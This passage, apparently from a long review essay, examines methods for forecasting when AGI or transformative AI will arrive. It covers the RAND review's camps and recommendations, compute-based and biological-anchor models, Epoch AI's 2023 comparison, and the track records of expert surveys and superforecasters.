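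The clustering also groups conditions with similar scores, but similar scores are not evidence that the conditions would occur together. An arms race and a sudden jump in capability both have high impact scores, so they tend to end up in the same scenario. Kilian and colleagues say they did not aim to predict a specific path. Their method is a thorough way to make sure planners consider unusual combinations, but it gives little help in deciding which ones to fund.

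### The RAND review

Sarma and colleagues apply the case for scenarios to the whole field in their April 2026 report for RAND. They set out to answer four questions:

- How can one make sense of surveys, prediction markets, models and scenarios together when their definitions and assumptions differ?
- How reliable is each method, and how much weight should it get?
- How should decision-makers act when experts disagree even about whether current approaches can lead to AGI?
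- Which gaps in the methods make them less useful for planning, and what research would fill those gaps?

They say their report is not a systematic review, in which researchers fix their search terms and selection rules beforehand. Because so much of the literature is outside journals, they relied on their own knowledge of the field to choose what to include. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the selection or easily tell what they missed.

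Language models wrote most of the text. The lead researcher supplied outlines, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 turned them into drafts, drawing partly on what they had learned in training. The human team checked the drafts, added recent publications and asked for revisions, often dozens of times. They found wrong dates, misattributed quotations, claims stated too confidently and references to papers that did not exist. Each co-author then checked every reference separately.

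The report still contains some errors. It misdescribes full automation of labour, as noted earlier, and it once attributes Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition of HLMI to the survey by Grace and colleagues, although its summary gives the correct one. These errors don't undermine the recommendations, but readers who need an exact definition or number should check the original study.

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three camps instead of averaging their forecasts. Paradigm-shift advocates disagree with each other so much that they take up two rows in the table.

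| Camp | What its members believe | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More computing power and gradual improvements to existing designs are enough, and AI will then speed up its own development | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates, nearer end | Deep learning is a sound basis but needs specific innovations | AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits, and something very different must come next | AGI in the 2050s or later |
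| Economic sceptics | Regulation, reorganisation and public resistance will slow the effects of AI, however capable it becomes | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is their example of a scaling maximalist. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who argues that language models don't understand the physical world, is a paradigm-shift advocate. These labels explain disagreements better than an average date would. If half of a group expects AGI in 2030 and half in 2055, the average is 2042 or 2043, when nobody in the group expects it.

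The economic sceptics don't fit neatly beside the others, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, because their view is about the effects of AGI rather than when it arrives. It would be clearer to place people on two scales, one for when AI becomes capable and one for how quickly its effects follow.

### Which signals to rely on

Sarma and colleagues also rate six signals that people use to judge how close AGI is.

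| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | May fail if training methods or designs change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
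| Economic forecasts | Low | No agreement on how fast AI will spread |

Scaling laws are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. "Robustness" here means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts arrival dates, so the high rating for computing power does not indicate when AGI will come. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgements, and the researchers give no scoring procedure that another team could apply.

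The movement of forecasts gets a high rating even though the dates themselves get a low one, because a biased group of forecasters can still notice that progress has sped up. This works only if the bias stays the same. If forecasters react to the same product launches and to one another, their dates can move together because the mood has changed. The dates have not always moved earlier, either, as the 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 gave a later combined date for HLMI in 2019.

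### What RAND recommends

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations. The opening three concern the use of forecasts, and the rest would improve the forecasts themselves.

1. Use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to plan around one date.
2. Build the capacity to adapt, and decide in advance which events should prompt a reassessment.
3. Ask conditional questions, such as how the timeline would change if a government restricted investment.
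4. Bring in other disciplines, including economics, cognitive science and the history of technology.
5. Have independent groups test the most influential forecasting models.
6. Pay for continuous, independent evaluation of what AI systems can do.
7. Track several indicators often enough to notice sudden changes.
8. Measure inside AI companies how much of their research AI is carrying out.

Independent testing would do most to improve the evidence on dates. Sarma and colleagues would focus it mainly on compute-based models, which they say nobody has systematically replicated. One team would rebuild a model from its published description to find errors, then vary the assumptions to see which ones change the forecast date most. Other teams would build rival models with a different structure. Critics would look for plausible circumstances in which the forecast would fail, and others would keep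 comparing the model's near-term predictions with events. The testers should not belong to the organisations whose future they are predicting, and they should work in several kinds of institution so that no single funder or government can end the effort.

Most of this work could begin now, without waiting for AGI. It can show that a forecast depends on one doubtful assumption or that its arithmetic is wrong, but it can't show that a forecast without these flaws is correct.

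### Can a scenario be wrong?

Unlike a forecast that gives a 50% chance by 2047, a set of scenarios that runs from stagnation to catastrophe doesn't commit its writers to anything, since whatever happens will resemble one of them. Some scenario writers accept this. CFG, a European think tank, describes its scenarios for advanced AI as "not predictive" and does not present its procedure as replicable. Such scenarios may still improve decisions, but their writers have no way to find out if they did the work badly.

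Detail creates a different problem, because readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing even though every added detail makes it less likely. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows one path from the systems of that time to AI that automates AI research. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that this format makes critics say which step they find implausible, and the reply that a chain of plausible steps can add up to an implausible story. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening.

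Readers can at least see when a detailed scenario falls behind schedule. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. Defenders of scenarios argue from cases like this that observable triggers make scenarios testable. If planners agree beforehand on the early signs of each future, they can learn which one they are in. *Artificial Canaries* proposes a method for identifying such signs for transformative AI, but the proposal is theoretical and others have yet to put it into practice. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

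Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what each result means, so Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to structure a continuing assessment.

That caution makes sense for policy, but it weakens the claim that triggers can test scenarios. One indicator in the RAND report is performance on tests of novel reasoning, which is meant to help show whether current approaches can achieve genuine reasoning. By February 2026 an AI model had scored about 85% on one such test, ARC-AGI-2. Sarma and colleagues considered it unclear whether such scores reflected better abstract reasoning or better handling of the test's format. Scaling maximalists can count the result as support,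 while paradigm-shift advocates can reply that the test was easier than it seemed or that the new models contain the innovations they had called for. The report does not give the score each camp would have expected, so the result cannot settle which was right.

A trigger helps decide between the camps when each gives it a probability and a deadline. Suppose scaling maximalists say there is an 80% chance that AI will pass a certain test by the end of 2028, and paradigm-shift advocates say 20%. If AI passes, someone who began undecided should consider the maximalists' view four times as likely (0.8/0.2), and if it fails, the odds are four to one the other way. Scenario planning done this way still depends on dated, numerical forecasts, but they cover the next year or two, so people can find out whether they were right in time to use the answer.

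## The case for modelling computing power

Anyone who builds a compute-based model has to write down the steps between today's computers and the predicted date, whereas a survey respondent can give a date without reasons. Readers who doubt the model's date can change the step they disagree with and see how much difference it makes.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could first obtain enough compute to train a "transformative model". She meant a single AI model that, run in many copies, would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. This question is narrower than asking when transformative AI will arrive, because it covers only one route. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, a 2022 summary of her report, explains why the narrower question is still informative. Compute has a fixed unit, and it looks like the ingredient that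 most limits progress, since many successful methods are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. Scaling laws also suggest that the benefits of adding compute are predictable.

Compute has also grown much faster than the efficiency of algorithms. Epoch AI estimated that compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while one study found that image-recognition algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years. At that rate, they would become only about 650 times more efficient in twelve years.

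Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, and a cleverer method might succeed earlier, so Epoch AI treats the forecast date for such a model as a "soft upper bound". Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's method on similar grounds in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date.

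### From compute to a date

Most compute-based models follow the same steps.

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train the target system with today's algorithms.
2. Project how much a developer will spend on its largest training run.
3. Project how many FLOP a dollar will buy.
4. Project how quickly better algorithms will reduce the compute needed.
5. Find the first year in which a developer can afford as much compute as the system needs.

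Suppose the system needs 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, developers can afford 10^27 FLOP, a thousandth of what they need. Suppose also that spending doubles every two years, the number of FLOP a dollar buys doubles every four years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every four years.

| | Now | In 5 years | In 10 years |
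|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $5.7 billion | $32 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^18 |
| FLOP affordable | 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^29 |
| FLOP needed | 10^30 | 4.2 × 10^29 | 1.8 × 10^29 |

Supply meets need after ten years. The general formula, as long as the trends hold, is

years = log₂(FLOP needed now / FLOP affordable now) / (1/*s* + 1/*h* + 1/*a*),

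where *s*, *h* and *a* are the doubling or halving times for spending, hardware and algorithms. Here the top is about 10 and the bottom is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

A tenfold error in the requirement moves this date by only 3.3 years. If algorithms halved the requirement every year instead of every four years, the wait would fall to under six years. If developers spent no more than $8 billion, the wait would rise to 14 years.

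Forecasters are usually unsure how much compute the system will need, so they assign a probability to each of several amounts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it needs 10^28 FLOP, a 50% chance that it needs 10^30, a 20% chance that it needs 10^33, and a 10% chance that no amount is enough. Suppose also that developers could afford the first three amounts after about 3, 10 and 20 years. The forecast is then a 20% chance that the system is built within five years, 70% within fifteen and 90% within twenty-five.

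### Biological anchors

The compute requirement is the hardest input to estimate because nobody has trained such a system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) started from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible, and considered six ways to estimate the compute needed to produce something like it. She called these estimates biological anchors.

Two of them count computation that has already happened in nature, either in one person's brain while growing up or in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. The other four use a formula:

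training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *KP*^*α* is the number of data points needed to train a model with *P* parameters. *H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives almost immediate feedback, but learning to run a long research project might not.

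| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like computing power, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
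| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps Cotra's weights for short and long horizons. Cotra named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty. She ruled out requirements below about 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already.

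For the other steps, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux" when she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

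Other people soon put their own numbers into her model. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changed the inputs and found that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute used inputs from superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, which lowered the chance by 2050 to about 20%. These critics disagree about prices, spending and algorithms, all of which they can later measure.

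### Epoch AI's review of 2023

In January 2023, Epoch AI published a literature review that compared ten forecasts of transformative AI or AGI. Epoch chose forecasts whose makers had explained them in some detail and that were easy to express as probabilities. This excluded Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts, which came with less explanation, and David Roodman's influential model of economic growth, which had no explicit AI forecast.

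Five of the ten were model-based, meaning that the date came from an explicit calculation.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
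| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Weighted average | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

Cotra's model and the whole brain emulation model (which concerns the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer) take an "inside view", projecting the particular inputs that a technology needs. The rest take an "outside view", based on broad historical patterns. The phase-transitions model uses the intervals between past changes in how economies grow, such as the Industrial Revolution. The insights-based model assumes that important AI discoveries will continue at the steady pace seen since 1945, and estimates what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made.

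Epoch AI's staff rated semi-informative priors highest among the outside views. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what one should believe about when AGI will arrive, knowing little more than how long people have been trying to build it. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the simplest version of his method, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimated chance.

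Suppose someone in 1956 had given the first year of AI research a 1-in-300 chance of producing AGI. After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, a standard version of the calculation puts the chance for the next year at 1 in 364, and for the sixteen years to 2036 at about 4%. Starting from a 1-in-2 chance would raise the figure for 2036 to 20%, but few people would have thought AGI that likely in the field's first year. Davidson also tried counting trials by researcher-years or by compute, so that years with more research count for more. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave between 1% and 18%.

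The remaining five forecasts were judgment-based. Their makers may have consulted models, but the final probabilities were their own opinions.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
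| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

Samotsvety is a team with a strong record in forecasting contests. Eight of its members predicted when AI would pass a demanding Turing test against a highly capable person with access to experts. The AI Impacts survey drew on 738 researchers, far more than any other forecast in the table, but received the lowest weight.

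Eight members of Epoch AI's staff set the weights. They judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely the makers of each judgment-based forecast were to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI scaled each person's numbers to add up to one and then averaged them. The staff disagreed widely about Cotra's model, giving it weights from 0.14 to 0.83, with an average of 0.50. Epoch AI asked readers to treat the weights as a rough guide to how far the staff trusted each forecast.

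Epoch AI combined the models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities, treating each weight as the chance that the model's assumptions are right. It combined the judgments by averaging the logarithms of the odds, reasoning that each forecaster had already considered the evidence as a whole. A probability of 60%, for example, is odds of 1.5 to 1. With the weights in the table, the combined odds for 2050 are 1.34 to 1, or 57%.

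The models' combined figures are less exact than they look. Averaging the percentages in the table directly gives 6%, 29% and 51%, and no weighted average of those five models could give 8% for 2030, because four of them are below 8%. The figures probably differ because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and averaged the curves. Treating the models as rival explanations is also questionable. When Epoch AI posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that brain emulation is a separate route to transformative AI. If several routes are open, transformative AI arrives when the first one succeeds, so averaging the models can give a date that is too late.

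The models' median is 2089, 44 years later than the judgment-based median of 2045, and Epoch AI did not merge the two. Half the weight among the models went to outside views that put most of their probability after 2100. The people making judgments seem to have relied more on recent progress in machine learning. Epoch AI noted that the forecasts also had different targets, so some of the gap may not be disagreement.

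### How the forecasts have moved

These dates are forecasts from 2022 and early 2023, and several of the forecasters have since changed their minds. Cotra had already moved her median from 2050 to 2040 by the time of the review. Her main reason was that AI might be transformative without automating science in general. Automating most of AI research could be enough, since the resulting systems could then help automate the rest. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as her model assumed.

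Davidson moved from outside views to compute in his 2023 framework, published by Open Philanthropy. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If software becomes ten times more efficient, each FLOP counts as ten. He also simulated an economy in which spending, hardware research and software research all raise effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that his model moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and that a later recalculation with measured inputs gave about 2030. It attributes Cotra's error mainly to algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year when she had expected it to grow by about 30%. *Takeoff speeds update* also reached 2030 for full economic automation, but both recalculations used Epoch AI's measurements, so they are not independent evidence.

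*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review of expert opinion, compares the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. Its publisher, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has close ties to effective altruism and later updated some of the figures.

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Main weakness, according to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | Selection, and an incentive to promote their products |
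| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Inconsistent answers and no forecasting expertise |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Probably selected for interest in AI |
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | 2047 | Less knowledge of AI |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 | Selected for thinking AI important |

80,000 Hours concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030, and prefers to reason from the underlying trends. It states that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but it gives only one set of answers from the tournament superforecasters, which can't show a change. Metaculus forecasters moved their average date much closer after 2020, then back by two years. By February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

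Forecasts that changed during 2026 mostly moved to earlier dates. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, now forecasts with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project. Their main milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Cotra, who now works at the evaluation organisation METR, compared ten predictions she had made in January with events up to mid-August. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimated milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She cautioned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

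Newer models still compare the compute needed with the compute available, but rely less on biology. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that its original model estimated the effective compute needed for an automated coder from METR's "time horizons". These measure the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. The model has 33 parameters. METR's *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026) uses eight, partly because a complex model can be harder to understand and more sensitive to its assumptions. Its author suspects that current trends in compute and automation will produce extremely powerful AI on "medium" timelines even without full automation of coding.

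Modelling compute can also reveal reasons to expect a later date. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) brought his forecast forward by about a year and thought AI research could plausibly be fully automated in 2028. But he expected AI companies to be using a huge fraction of the world's new chips by 2030. After that, they could no longer grow by taking chips from phones, games and other computers, so training compute would have to grow more slowly.

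## Can expert judgement about distant AI be trusted?

Like surveys, compute-based forecasts rest on expert opinions about things nobody has measured. Cotra chose the weights for her biological anchors, and Epoch AI's staff decided how far to trust each model. Critics doubt that experts know more than other people about when advanced AI will arrive. They also doubt that a questionnaire can get a stable date from an expert who does know something.

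### Do experts differ from everyone else?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known case against the experts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions were much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction in both groups was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala had expected something like this, because people become good at judging things when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, and nobody gets such feedback on predictions of human-level AI.

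Their evidence has limits. It comes from predictions that people chose to make in public, and somebody who thinks AI is centuries away has less reason to write about it. Non-experts may also give the same dates as experts because they have read what the experts said.

Later surveys that asked experts and non-experts the same questions did find differences, but not in a consistent direction. AI researchers in Walsh's survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2061, 22 years later than readers of a news article did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. There, by contrast, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while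 the median member of the public expected 10%. Walsh's readers had chosen an article about a program that beat poker professionals, so they were probably more impressed by AI than the general public.

These differences show that experts have their own opinions, but not that those opinions are better. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. This counts against expert opinion, because we would expect computer scientists' forecasts to differ more from economists' if technical knowledge of AI made its future much clearer. Individual experts disagreed a great deal, however. Disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

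### One survey, several dates

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that answers depend on how the question is asked. It randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question about human-level performance, so differences between the groups' answers can't come from one group having more sceptics, except by chance.

| How the researchers asked | Years from 2023 |
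|---|---|
| HLMI: "In how many years will the chance be 10%, 50%, 90%?" | 17 |
| HLMI: "What is the chance in 10, 20, 50 years?" | 34 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 |
| Full automation of labour, both versions combined | 93 |

The first four words of each question in this table paraphrase the survey, and the figures are the times to a 50% chance. Swapping which number respondents were given and which they were asked for doubled the forecast time to HLMI. The gap between the last two rows is the one between 2047 and 2116, which is still unexplained.

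Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the direct answer about HLMI and far from the one about labour. This mildly supports the earlier date, but the method assumes steady progress, and reaching human level in one area of research is easier than reaching it in every task.

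Someone using such a survey could ignore the dates themselves and track how they change between rounds, since a bias in the wording should affect every round alike. ChatGPT launched between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers' combined date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. This 13-year shift is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0001 among people who gave years for fixed probabilities). But it is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking, so anyone comparing surveys with different wording could easily mistake one effect for the other.

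Changes in the survey dates are a poor guide in other respects. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved by only one year. The date for full automation of labour went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. Of the 18 specific tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 got later dates in the newer surveys. Researchers do react to events, but revising a forecast after a breakthrough doesn't show that they can predict the next one.

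### What old technology forecasts show

Researchers in other fields have checked expert forecasts of technology against results. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), by Jing Meng and colleagues, compares expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. The model forecasts used Moore's law and Wright's law, and only data available when the experts made their predictions. The models' central estimates were closer than the experts', and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology.

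The experts' ranges for costs in 2030 were generally narrower than the models', which is worrying because the true cost had often fallen outside the experts' earlier ranges. But Meng's comparison relied on yearly solar panel prices, and there is no similar yearly data for HLMI.

Carie Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting* (2012) and a related 2013 journal article she wrote with Shannon Fye and others covered a wider range of technologies. The article found that forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or covered a shorter period. None of the seven other attributes tested made a significant difference. However, a larger share of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. Forecasts were about as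 likely to be too early as too late.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favourable verdict in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They had specialists assess what writers in the 1990s had predicted for about 2020, and rated the overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. This is encouraging for forecasts about AI, which is an information technology. But armed forces pay for many of the technologies that military writers predict, which helps the predictions come true. Also, few of the forecasts were about something as hard to define as human-level intelligence.

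Mullins's distinction between whether something will happen and when fits the AI surveys rather well. Most researchers surveyed agree that machines will eventually match people, but their estimates of the year differ by decades.

### Experts against superforecasters

Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether expertise helps by having experts compete with superforecasters, people who are good at forecasting but need not be experts in the subject. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025) reports the results. From June to October 2022, 169 participants from the two groups predicted both near-term events and long-run threats to humanity, and earned rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.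 Both groups barely changed their forecasts over months of argument.

By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and the superforecasters had performed equally well overall, so these results don't show which group's forecasts for 2100 to trust. Even a clear win for one group would have been limited evidence, because forecasting events three years away may take different skills from forecasting events 78 years away.

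Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. The experts' forecast was better, since they gave the outcome nearly four times the probability, but they too had thought it very unlikely.

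The equal score across all 38 questions is also based on fewer than 38 independent tests, because forecasters who underestimate the pace of AI progress tend to miss several AI questions at once.

### The expert panel from 2025 to 2026

The panel's surveys are newer than the one by Grace and colleagues, which was published in a journal in 2025 but uses data from 2023. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, experts considered which of three scenarios would best match AI at the end of 2030. On average, they gave 28% to "slow progress", in which AI would remain a capable assistant, 23% to "rapid progress", in which it would rival or surpass the best human minds, and about half to the scenario in between. At the time, the leaders of the main AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029.

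Panel members will decide the answer themselves by a vote in December 2030, so the forecast is partly about other people's opinions. In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", which is already hard to reconcile with events. Other features of the scenario, such as clumsy household robots, could still hold in 2030, so the panel members will have to decide which features matter more.

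The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040. On its scale, 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity, 9 is a "technology of the millennium" like agriculture, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and by only 0.07 for the public.

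These shifts are small for nine months of rapid progress. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. In the first wave, experts gave AI a 32% chance of reaching level 9 or above by 2040, and in the eighth they gave it 35%. The organisers consider the scale too subjective to resolve, so they will not score these answers and offered prizes only for well-argued reasons.

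In the update, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. AGI here means a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is easier to satisfy than Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI because it leaves out manual work. The panellists were again forecasting when more than half of them would vote that AGI exists.

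Experts gave two answers. The median chance that this would happen before 2100 was 80%, and the median year, *if* it happened by then, was 2050. The two have to be multiplied to give an ordinary forecast:

| Year | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, halfway between the last two rows, rather than in 2050. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but commentators treat shifts of about seven years as news.

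Participants in the same wave also made a forecast that could be tested much sooner, about METR's time horizons for software tasks. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the increase that experts expected over eight months had occurred in less than three months.

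Part of that speed reflects when METR published its measurement, since the model existed before METR listed it. But a record can only rise, so the experts' year-end forecast was already almost certain to be either right or too low.

### The 2018 survey's test questions

*Forecasting Transformative AI* describes four "calibration" questions that the 2018 survey included for this kind of check. Each asked for the probability of an AI milestone within about three years. One was about DeepMind's achievements, two were about driverless cars, and the last differed between the conferences. In the standard classification of driverless cars, level four means a car needs no human help but works only in limited conditions, and level five means it can drive wherever a person could.

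| Milestone | What happened |
|---|---|
| Level-four cars available by the end of 2019 | Waymo gave some driverless rides to a limited group near Phoenix |
| Level-five cars available by the end of 2021 | No |
| OpenAI beats a professional team at the video game Dota 2 (asked in Stockholm) | Lost at the world championship in August 2018, beat the reigning champions in April 2019 |
| Deepfakes, or realistic fake videos, affect the coming American elections (asked in Prague) | No established case |

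Only the level-five question has an answer that doesn't depend on details. Whether level-four cars were "available" in 2019 depends on whether access for a small group of passengers counts. The answer about Dota 2 depends on the deadline, and the preprint summarises the questions without giving their full wording. It also leaves out the probabilities that people gave, so we can't tell from the outcomes alone which way these experts erred. Giving level-five cars a high average probability would have been too optimistic, whereas a low average would have shown good judgement.

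The researchers couldn't wait for the outcomes, so they tried a shortcut they called naive calibration. They assumed that nobody without inside information should answer 0% or 100%, and found that 41 of 157 experts had done so at least once. They added this measure to their regression and considered the results inconclusive. The shortcut would also penalize anyone who gave level-five self-driving cars a 0% chance of arriving by 2021, an answer that was overconfident but correct.

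Another question in the same survey is a better test. Respondents saw an OpenAI graph in which the computing power used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, and estimated the probability that this trend would continue. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI*, their combined forecast put the chance of it lasting another ten years at more than 75%.

The trend did not last five years. If compute had kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would have grown by a factor of 2^(60/3.5), or about 145,000, in that time. The largest system on the graph was AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, and by Epoch AI's estimates GPT-4 used around a hundred times as much compute in 2023. That is still very fast growth, but the trend the experts expected to continue would have produced over a thousand times more. They were far too optimistic about an input that many of them worked with every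 day. They may have focused more on the slope of the graph than on the cost of the hardware needed to sustain it.

### The Millennium Prize question

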